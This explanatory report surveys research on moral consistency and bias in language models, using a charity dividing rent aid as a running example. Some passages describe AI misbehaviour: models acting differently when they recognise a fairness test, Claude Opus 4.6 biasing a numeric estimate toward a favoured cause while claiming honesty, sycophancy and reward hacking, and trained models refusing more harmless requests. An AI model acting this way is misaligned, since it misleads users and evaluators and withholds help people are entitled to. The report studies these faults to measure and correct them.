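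Giving invariance and sensitivity equal weight would put the equal splitter at 50%, but it would hide other differences between models. The model in the example would score 87%, the average of 89% and 85%. Another model could get the same score by passing 99% of the invariance tests and 75% of the sensitivity tests. A charity that mainly worries about overlooking need should prefer the first model, but it couldn't identify that model from the combined score.

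### MORPH-1K

Some researchers test whether a model identifies the same moral considerations when irrelevant material surrounds a case, without asking it to decide anything. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) introduced MORPH-1K for this purpose, a benchmark of 1,000 short stories, written by GPT-5.4, in which someone faces a moral conflict. The stories cover five kinds of moral concern, such as fairness and loyalty, in settings that range from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders.

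The researchers added three classes of irrelevant material:

- a short emotional passage before the story, taken from Shaw and colleagues' set;
- extra details within the story;
- an unrelated earlier conversation with a chatbot.

Two experts checked a sample of 30 stories with added details and agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then listed all the morally relevant features of each story with and without the added details.

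To compare the lists, Kilov and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector (here, a list of 4,096 numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|).

It equals 1 when they point the same way. The researchers matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other, then averaged these similarities.

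They also calibrated a threshold for each model by comparing its answers across 500 pairs of unrelated stories. The average similarity was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. When irrelevant material was added to the same story, the averages were between 0.80 and 0.86, and each was above that model's threshold by about 0.16 or more.

The number of features listed changed significantly for most combinations of model and added material. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the added material mostly affected how finely the models divided their lists, while the content stayed stable. To check the measure, they tested Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model from 2024. It scored at or below the threshold for several kinds of added material, which shows that the measure can detect large failures.

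The threshold is easy to pass because it requires only that two answers about the same story be more alike than answers about unrelated stories. A stricter test would also measure the similarity between two sets of answers to the same unchanged story. A score of 0.83 would mean the added material had almost no effect if that similarity were 0.84, but a considerable effect if it were 0.95.

Averaging can also hide the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of Grace's case, and nine have matches in the second list with a similarity of 0.9. The tenth, her eviction on Friday, is missing from the second list, so its closest match has a similarity of only 0.6. The average is still 0.87, although the missing feature may be the one that should decide the allocation.

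Kilov and colleagues warn that a model could seem stable by giving generic answers, such as "fairness, honesty and harm", to every story, which is equivalent to always splitting money equally. Their separate thresholds offer some protection, since a model that gave the same list for every story would have a threshold as high as its score. A more direct check would be to change a relevant fact and see whether the list changes.

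### Contradictions between similar prompts

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Incoherent by Design?*. They gave three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B) four moral scenarios. In one, a library manager with limited funds must choose between prioritizing busy branches and giving everyone equal access. In another, someone must decide whether to lie to their mother, who has dementia and keeps asking for her dead husband.

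For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts in the style of each of three ethical theories. Deontology judges acts by duties and rules, utilitarianism by their consequences, and virtue ethics by the character they express. The researchers then translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. They looked for contradictions between answers to prompts in the same style.

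The rate of contradiction reached 78% (seven of nine pairs of answers), but only for the lie to the mother with prompts about duties. Across the whole study, the reported rates amount to 19 contradictory pairs out of 108. The library scenario, the closest to the allocations discussed here, had one contradiction in 27 pairs.

Nokhiz and colleagues describe the three prompts in each set as equivalent, but some make opposing arguments. In one, lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth, while in another, telling her the truth puts rigid adherence to a rule above the duty to protect her. Both then ask, "Is this morally correct?", so a model could consistently answer no to both. The prompts are not minimal pairs, and the researchers don't describe repeating identical prompts to establish a baseline.

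The translation into logic may also exaggerate the disagreement. According to one answer, the morality of the lie depended on motives and consequences. According to another, it depended on weighing honesty against protection from harm. Nokhiz and colleagues treat these as not fully aligned, but one person could believe both.

### Why the two studies disagree

MORPH-1K added distractions to a story, while many of Nokhiz and colleagues' prompts added an argument. It also used much more capable models and had them reason at length. Some of the disagreement could come from the difference in models alone, since in Shaw and colleagues' study the same emotional passages affected some small models much more than they affected GPT-4.1.

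The measures also detect different failures. Suppose a model lists the three tenants' debts and Grace's eviction every time, but gives Grace $400 when she comes first on the list and $250 when she comes last. The model would score as almost perfectly stable on MORPH-1K's measure. If the model instead gave her $400 both times but justified it with incompatible principles, a search for contradictions would detect a fault even though each tenant received the same amount both times. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run both measures on the same models and pairs of prompts. For an allocation, they should also record the amounts.

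### Tests that models recognise

A model may behave well only because it recognises a test. This may be why Lukk found a larger average racial gap in disguised comparisons ($121) than in open ones ($36). In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) investigated this further by having five newer models judge fictional job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients.

When four candidates differed only in names that signalled their race, the models ranked them as tied every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Lukk had suggested that equal treatment was specific to race and gender, because models rarely split money equally when the causes of need differed. The hobby result fits a simpler explanation, that the models tie candidates who do not differ in anything important. But when asked what the hobby comparison was for,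 the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, so they may have ranked the candidates as tied because they recognised a test.

Asking models whether they recognize a fairness test can also produce misleading results. When choosing from a list of possible purposes, the models called 70% of the disguised comparisons fairness tests, but they said the same of 74% of the placebo comparisons, in which every candidate had a name from the same group. When they answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised comparisons as fairness tests.

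Placebos also help to measure bias by showing how large the chance differences between groups tend to be in disguised comparisons. To check that a test can detect a real bias, the tester can plant one by shifting the results against a group by a known amount. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 and their analysis recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, it recovered 0.08, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A report of "no bias found" should therefore state the smallest bias that the test could reliably have found.

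A model's own account of its reasoning can't replace testing with paired prompts. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how many spots all living giraffes have. The user added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one case, where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and lowered its estimate to 36 million, while repeatedly saying the estimate was honest. The researchers measured the bias by comparing prompts in which the good cause needed a low number with prompts in which it needed a high one.

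### Misleading cues and single formats

A name can suggest social class or foreignness as well as race, and different cues for the same group can produce opposite results. So a tester should use several cues and several examples of each. The cases must also be the same for every group. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, the Black and white applicants had different applications, and a new wording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants'. The effect fell to 0.01 points when the researchers compared matching applications.

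The format of the question can matter as much as the cue. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for Lukk's reversal between ratings and rankings in hiring, lending and emergency care, and did not find it. When they ran Lukk's own appeals on their models, both effects went in the direction he had reported, but either could have been due to chance. The reversal may therefore depend on the material. They also allowed ties, and suggest that forcing models to choose an order may have caused some of the original reversal.

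*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten methods of measuring bias on the same ten frontier models. The methods all found bias, but their rankings of the models were statistically indistinguishable from random. Tests that forced a choice tended to find decisions that favoured women, while tests of freely written text tended to find male stereotypes. A charity choosing a model should therefore test it in the format its caseworkers will use, since the result may not hold in another.

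### Scoring contested features

Whether a model should give less to a tenant who gambled depends on a policy about responsibility, so a tester shouldn't build an answer into the score. In Lukk's table of results, for example, an arrow marks higher scores as better on his measure of how closely models follow people in penalising blame. Lukk warns about this measure, but a buyer who looked only at the table might choose a model because it penalises blame.

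A more neutral method is to report the effect in dollars. The tester swaps the causes of the tenants' debts, as in the pair about Grace and Tom, and calculates

gap = average share when a tenant gambled − average share when the same tenant was in hospital.

The tester then repeats the test with each policy written into the prompt. The table shows invented results for three models.

| Model | No policy stated | Told to ignore the cause | Told to give less for gambling |
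|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| B | −$150 | $0 | −$150 |
| C | −$150 | −$140 | −$160 |

A charity that wants to ignore blame could use A, or B with an instruction to ignore it, while one that wants blame to count could use B or C. Only B can follow both policies, and a tester can give it credit for that without deciding which policy is right. When the prompt states no policy, the tester can instead score whether the model tells the caseworker that the division depends on a disputed view of responsibility.

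Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took a similar approach to persuasive sentences. Because these might be evidence or just rhetoric, they reported which way each one moved the verdicts rather than counting every change as an error. For example, the models blamed the writer slightly more often when the writer added a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

Averaging the opposing views would not make the score neutral. If one policy requires a gap of $0 and the other a gap of −$150, a target of −$75 would reward a model that follows neither policy.

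## Training for the right invariances

When a test shows that a model gives Grace more rent money if she is listed first, the developer has to correct the model. The developer could train it on thousands of correct allocations, but somebody would have to write them, and people disagree about many of the answers. Consistency training uses the model's own answers instead. The developer takes a prompt that the model already handles well, changes it in a way that shouldn't matter, and trains the model to answer the changed prompt as it answers the original.

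### Matching the answer or the internal states

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used this method against sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. The clean prompts were multiple-choice questions. The altered prompts added the user's preference for a wrong option, for example "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

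In the output version of the method, the model first answers the clean prompt. Training then makes it more likely to give exactly the same answer to the altered prompt. If the clean answer consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | altered prompt, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

A loss measures how far a model is from the desired behaviour, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. If the clean answer is just "B" and the user's hint lowers the probability of "B" to 50%, the loss is 0.69. If the hint lowers it only to 90%, the loss is 0.11.

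The activation version ignores the answer and compares what happens inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer it has a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The loss is

loss = average over *t* and *l* of ‖*h*ₜ,ₗ(altered) − *h*⁰ₜ,ₗ(clean)‖²,

where *h*ₜ,ₗ is the list for token *t* after layer *l*, and *h*⁰ is the same list in the original model, which stays fixed. The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists. Irpan and colleagues compared only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because comparing every position had made training unstable. A control vector also acts on activations, but only while the model answers, whereas this training changes the model permanently.

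A preliminary experiment suggested the idea could work. The researchers copied the clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the altered prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations of a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

The next table shows the results for a much larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, given without hints.

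| Training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Correct without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Output version | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Activation version | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Answers written by an older model | 81.4% | 66.4% |

The output version made Gemini slightly less sycophantic but also slightly less accurate. The activation version reduced accuracy more, and its gain could be due to chance. However, Gemini had little room to improve. Gemma 3 27B avoided the wrong answer only 67.8% of the time before training, and reached about 80% with either version without losing accuracy. As the last row of the table shows, training Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of its own made it much worse at the exam.

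Both versions also helped models resist attempts to get around their safeguards, although Gemini then refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much.

### Matching attention and MLP layers

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. The attention part determines how much each token draws on the other tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, developed a version of consistency training for each part:

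MLP loss = average of [1 − cosine similarity of *m*(altered) and *m*(clean)]

attention loss = average of JSD(*A*(altered), *A*(clean)).

Here *m* is the list of numbers inside the MLP, and *A* is the set of proportions in which a token draws on other tokens. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of proportions are and is zero when they are identical. If a token drew 30% of its attention from the size of Grace's debt in one version and 10% in the other, training would push the two figures closer together.

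The researchers tested all four methods on five open models. They measured bias as the rise in the probability of an answer when the user suggests it. The table shows how much of this bias remained on new questions of the same type, and how often the models agreed with users in a different sycophancy test, where an unbiased model would score 50%.

| What training matched | Bias remaining | Agreement in the other test |
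|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 90% |
| Answers | 78% | 78% |
| Activations after each layer | 4% | 80% |
| MLP activations | 19% | 84% |
| Attention | 2% | 84% |

Three of the methods eliminated most or nearly all of the bias they targeted, but the models still usually agreed with users in the other test. A developer who trains a model to ignore the order of claimants therefore shouldn't assume that it will also ignore their names or dialect.

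The output version did much worse here than in the earlier study, where it matched the activation version. The training set-ups differed in several ways, so it is too early to rank the methods. Training can also affect unrelated behaviour. After MLP training against sycophancy, Gemma 3 27B's replies to users who kept rejecting its answers sounded more frustrated, scoring 5.9 instead of 4.5 on a ten-point scale.

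### A general objective for self-consistency

Developers usually train a model by judging each answer separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this misses faults that only become visible when one compares answers to related prompts. They propose a function *φ* that equals 0 when a pair of answers has the required relation and −1 when it doesn't. Training would then maximise

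ordinary objective + *λ* × average *φ*,

where *λ* sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary objective has to stay because a model could get a perfect *φ* by giving the same bland answer to everything, much like the model that always splits money equally.

One of their proposals concerns irrelevant facts about the user. Let *b* be a chat history that reveals the user's background, and *q* the user's question. The developer creates a second history, *b*′, with a different background but the same task-relevant facts, and trains the model so that

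*p*(answer | *b*, *q*) ≈ *p*(answer | *b*′, *q*).

For a shopping agent, *b* could be a rich user's inbox, *b*′ a poor user's, and *q* a request for the cheapest flight. Pres and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and they limit it to questions for which background doesn't matter, so it would not apply to Nadia's question about cancer screening.

The required relation need not be sameness. Under what mathematicians call equivariance, a known change in the prompt should produce a known change in the answer:

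*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*f*(*x*)).

For example, if *g* reorders the claimants, *g*′ reorders the amounts to match. Pres and colleagues also discuss models that adapt to users' values. Users with the same values should get similar answers, and users with different values may get answers that differ in a way the developer has specified. The model should get these values from the users themselves and not infer them from traits such as race.

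### How the same loss can teach a model to ignore need

The consistency losses penalise any change in the answer across the pairs of prompts the developer supplies, but they do not identify which differences between prompts are irrelevant.

Suppose a developer wants a model to resist sob stories, and asks another AI to rewrite thousands of aid applications "with different personal details". Some of the rewrites raise Leila's debt from $200 to $300. If the model is trained to give her the same amount either way, it learns to ignore need. If other rewrites turn a hardship fund into a refund, it also learns to ignore what the money is for. The training loss would fall steadily, so the developer would see no sign of a problem.

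The method also copies mistakes in the clean answer. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately made open models sycophantic by training them on maths problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model always confirmed it. The models then often confirmed wrong answers too, such as a claim that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14. (It is 7.)

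On average, consistency training raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points in its activation version and 10.0 in its output version. The output figure is less certain because sycophancy fell in seven of the 20 runs. Irpan and colleagues had started with ordinary models, which usually answered the clean prompts well, whereas the models in this experiment often already showed the fault in their clean answers.

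Africa and Mani had also induced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, and the same training greatly reduced it. They suggest that consistency training reinforces stable behaviours, such as agreeing with the user, and suppresses erratic ones. If this also holds for allocation, a bias that always favours the same group would be harder to train away than one whose favoured group changes from prompt to prompt.

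Irpan and colleagues filtered some of their data to avoid copying bad answers. A charity could filter its data too, but someone would have to recognise a good division of the money, which is part of the work the method was meant to avoid.

The order of claimants poses a further difficulty because no order is neutral. Suppose the original prompts list tenants alphabetically and the model favours whoever comes first. The target answers then give extra money to people with names early in the alphabet. The trained model may keep favouring those people wherever they appear in the list, and it would then pass every test of whether order changes its allocations. A better target would be the model's average allocation over several orders.

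### An objective with two parts

To avoid teaching a model to ignore need, a developer can treat relevant and irrelevant pairs differently. The following objective is a construction for illustration, and nobody has trained an allocation model with it:

loss = *a* × (money that moves) + *b* × max(0, *m* − gain).

The first term applies to irrelevant pairs. "Money that moves" is half the sum of the absolute changes in everyone's shares, so each dollar that passes from one person to another counts once. The second term applies to relevant pairs. "Gain" is the increase in the share of the claimant the change should favour, and *m* is the increase the developer wants. The second term stops falling once the gain reaches *m*, so the model can't reduce the loss further by giving that person everything. The developer would average the loss over many pairs and add it to the ordinary training objective.

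The charity has $900 for Leila, Tom and Grace, who owe $200, $300 and $700. Suppose an untrained model gives them $150, $250 and $500.

- Irrelevant pair: the caseworker lists Grace first. The model now gives Leila $130, Tom $210 and Grace $560, so $60 has moved.
- Relevant pair: Leila's debt rises to $300. The model gives her $160, a gain of $10. Division in proportion to need would raise her share by $58 and the capped rule by $100, so the developer sets *m* at $50, which either rule satisfies.

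With *a* = *b* = 1, the loss is 60 + (50 − 10) = 100. The table compares this with a loss that penalises all movement in both pairs, as careless consistency training would.

| Model | Loss if all change is penalised | Two-part loss |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60 + 10 = 70 | 60 + 40 = 100 |
| Equal split | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 50 = 50 |
| In proportion to need | 0 + 58 = 58 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Equal shares capped at need | 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

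When the loss penalises all change, the equal split scores best and the capped rule worst. Under the two-part loss, both rules based on need are acceptable, and the charity chooses between them.

With these weights, the equal split still scores better than the untrained model, so training could move the model towards equal splits before it learns to respond to need. In this example, setting *b* above 6 would make the equal split score worse than the untrained model.

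A pair's classification also depends on the purpose. If the $900 is a refund that belongs to the tenants equally, Leila's larger debt should not affect the split, so the same edit produces an irrelevant pair. The training data needs both cases, or the model may learn that a larger debt always justifies more money. A developer's written principles can help, but someone still has to apply them to each feature. Contested features, such as Grace's gambling, can stay out of both lists unless the prompt states a policy on them.

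A similar approach has worked on another task, training reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training and often learn to favour superficial features such as length. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) taught reward models both sensitivity and invariance. To teach sensitivity, they had an AI make an answer better or worse in one important respect, such as accuracy, and trained the reward model to prefer the better version. To teach invariance, they placed two answers under an unrelated question, where both were useless, and labelled them a tie.

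Average accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose by up to 5.4%, with larger gains on safety and reasoning. The researchers did not have to list the superficial features in advance, which would be useful for aid applications, since nobody can foresee every irrelevant detail that people will include. They did have to identify the features that matter, and they used an AI to do so, but for a hardship fund the charity should decide which features matter.

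### Consistent verdicts that are no better

Training can also make a model more consistent in one respect without improving its judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* when they trained Gemma 4 4B, a small model, to argue well about moral dilemmas. They rewarded good arguments, hoping this would lead to better judgements, and did not use consistency training.

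The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory, then compared every pair itself, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training rewarded the arguments the model preferred.

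The trained model was then tested on material it had not seen and compared with the untrained model, which was given four worked examples in the prompt. Some of these examples were chosen at random, and others targeted the faults under study.

| | Untrained | Trained | Four random examples | Four targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
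| Sided with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |

The first row covers 680 ambiguous dilemmas, and the others cover everyday requests for advice. For the second row, the researchers presented each dispute from both sides and counted how often the model agreed with whoever was telling the story.

Training more than halved the effect of order but barely changed how often the model sided with the narrator. The model also gave blunter advice and used "must" and "should" more often. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable, the only test with clear right answers, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

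An allocation model could fail in the same way. Suppose it gives the clock to Ruth or Omar depending on which of them writes to it. It would pass a test that changed only the order of their names, and a developer who saw the improved result might conclude that the model had become fairer.

The targeted examples required no training, and they reduced the effect of order and the model's tendency to side with the narrator more than training did. But they also made the model accept the user's framing far more often and call 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from five. The model scored its own answers, so the framing figures reliably show only the direction of the change. When a larger model scored the answers, the untrained version accepted the user's framing in 54.3% of cases and the trained version in 58.6%.

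De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model and ran each set-up once. Two variants, one with AI-written dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, also reduced order effects without making the model side less with the narrator. The gain in consistency did not carry over to judging pairs of arguments written by people, where order changed the trained model's preference in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training.

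### Hiding names and other details

A charity that can't train a model can still control what the model sees and what happens to its answers. The easiest measure is to tell the model to ignore race and gender, but this can backfire. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this instruction on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. They compared each answer with the model's answer to a version of the question that left out race and gender.

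| Instruction | GPT-4.1's average distance from its blind answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 |

These distances are in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of "yes". A distance of 3.85 could move the chance of "yes" from 50% to 98%, but it would hardly affect an answer that was already nearly certain. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the model gave when it really didn't know. A small Qwen model behaved similarly.

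Removing the information works better because it then can't affect the model's answer. Christian and Mazor let models send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used this option in only 24% of cases, and a third of its redacted prompts still contained "he" or "she". When the researchers supplied the answer to a properly redacted prompt, the models mostly followed it. A charity can redact every application before giving it to a model, so that it doesn't depend on the model to do so.

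Other details can still reveal what the charity has removed. A neighbourhood, a school or a place of worship can suggest race, and a mention of pregnancy usually reveals sex. Dialect can also affect the answer and is harder to remove. The charity could have another model rewrite every letter in the same plain style, but the rewrite might leave out a fact that would have helped the tenant.

Blinding also removes relevant information. A tenant's age may determine which other benefits she can claim. If the charity deletes the names, it can't spot duplicate applications or check later whether one group received less, so it should store the names separately.

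The charity also needs to test each redaction, since hiding one trait sometimes widened the gap between what shopping agents recommended to rich and poor users.

### Shuffling the claimants and averaging

To deal with order effects, the charity can send the same case several times with the tenants in different orders, then average each tenant's share. With three tenants, it can use all six orders. Ten tenants have more than 3.6 million orders, but ten requests are enough to put each tenant in every position once. Averaging then cancels any fixed bonus for coming first, but it doesn't remove a bias that stays the same in every order, such as one against a dialect.

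Averaging can also combine two reasonable divisions into a bad one. Suppose the model applies the capped rule in half the orders and divides in proportion to need in the other half.

| | Leila owes $200 | Tom owes $300 | Grace owes $700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped rule | $200 | $300 | $400 |
| In proportion to need | $150 | $225 | $525 |
| Average | $175 | $262.50 | $462.50 |

If the landlords evict anyone who still owes rent, the capped rule keeps Leila and Tom housed, but the average keeps nobody housed. The charity should therefore look at the separate answers before averaging them. If the answers follow different rules, the charity needs to choose one rule.

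A hospital can't split a kidney between two patients to average a model's answers. It could instead ask about the patients in both orders and accept the model's choice only if it stays the same. If the choice changes, a doctor can decide, or the hospital can draw lots if the two claims really are equal.

### Fixed criteria and rules applied by code

The charity can also write down which facts count, such as debt, eviction date and number of children, and have the model assess each one separately for every tenant. A caseworker can then see which assessment led to an odd result. But the model may overlook anything not on the list, such as a tenant's need to move away from a violent partner.

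The model may also fail to follow the written criteria, as happened in Hosseini and Khanna's experiments. It is more reliable to have the model read the letters and record each tenant's debt, and have a short program divide the money by the capped rule. The same recorded debts then always produce the same shares, whatever the order of the names, the tone of the letters or the persona in the prompt.

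The model can still make errors when it reads the letters. Suppose Grace writes that she has paid $500 of her $1,200 rent, and the model records her debt as $500 instead of $700. Dividing the money in proportion to need would then give her $450 instead of $525, while the capped rule would still give her $400. A caseworker can find and correct a wrong figure on a form much more easily than a vague preference inside a model.

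Code can use only the facts its designers included, so the charity needs a person who can make exceptions. Arkansas's home-care formula shows that a fixed rule can do serious harm when the officials who use it can't explain it. The capped rule is simple enough to explain to a tenant in a sentence.

### Which methods researchers have tested on allocation

Most of the evidence on training comes from other tasks.

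| Method | Tested on dividing things? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training, all four versions | No | Exam questions with a misleading hint |
| Training to ignore irrelevant user background | No | A proposal only |
| Separate training pairs for sensitivity and invariance | No | Reward models |
| Rewarding good arguments, or adding examples to the prompt | No | Moral dilemmas and requests for advice |
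| Hiding information | Partly | Yes-or-no decisions about people; shopping recommendations |
| Shuffling and averaging | Not as a remedy | Studies that measured order effects in division problems |
| Stating the criterion | Yes | Division of indivisible goods, with mixed results |
| A rule applied by code | Yes, when people's values are already in numbers | Thousands of division problems |

One study fine-tuned models on an allocation task, choosing between kidney patients, but trained them to match people's choices rather than to ignore irrelevant changes.

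To test the two-part objective directly, researchers would train one copy of a model on both kinds of pairs and another on irrelevant pairs alone. They would then give both copies cases with features that had not appeared in training. If the first copy responded to a new kind of need, such as a medical bill, and ignored a new kind of irrelevant detail, it would have learned something more general than the list of features in its training data.
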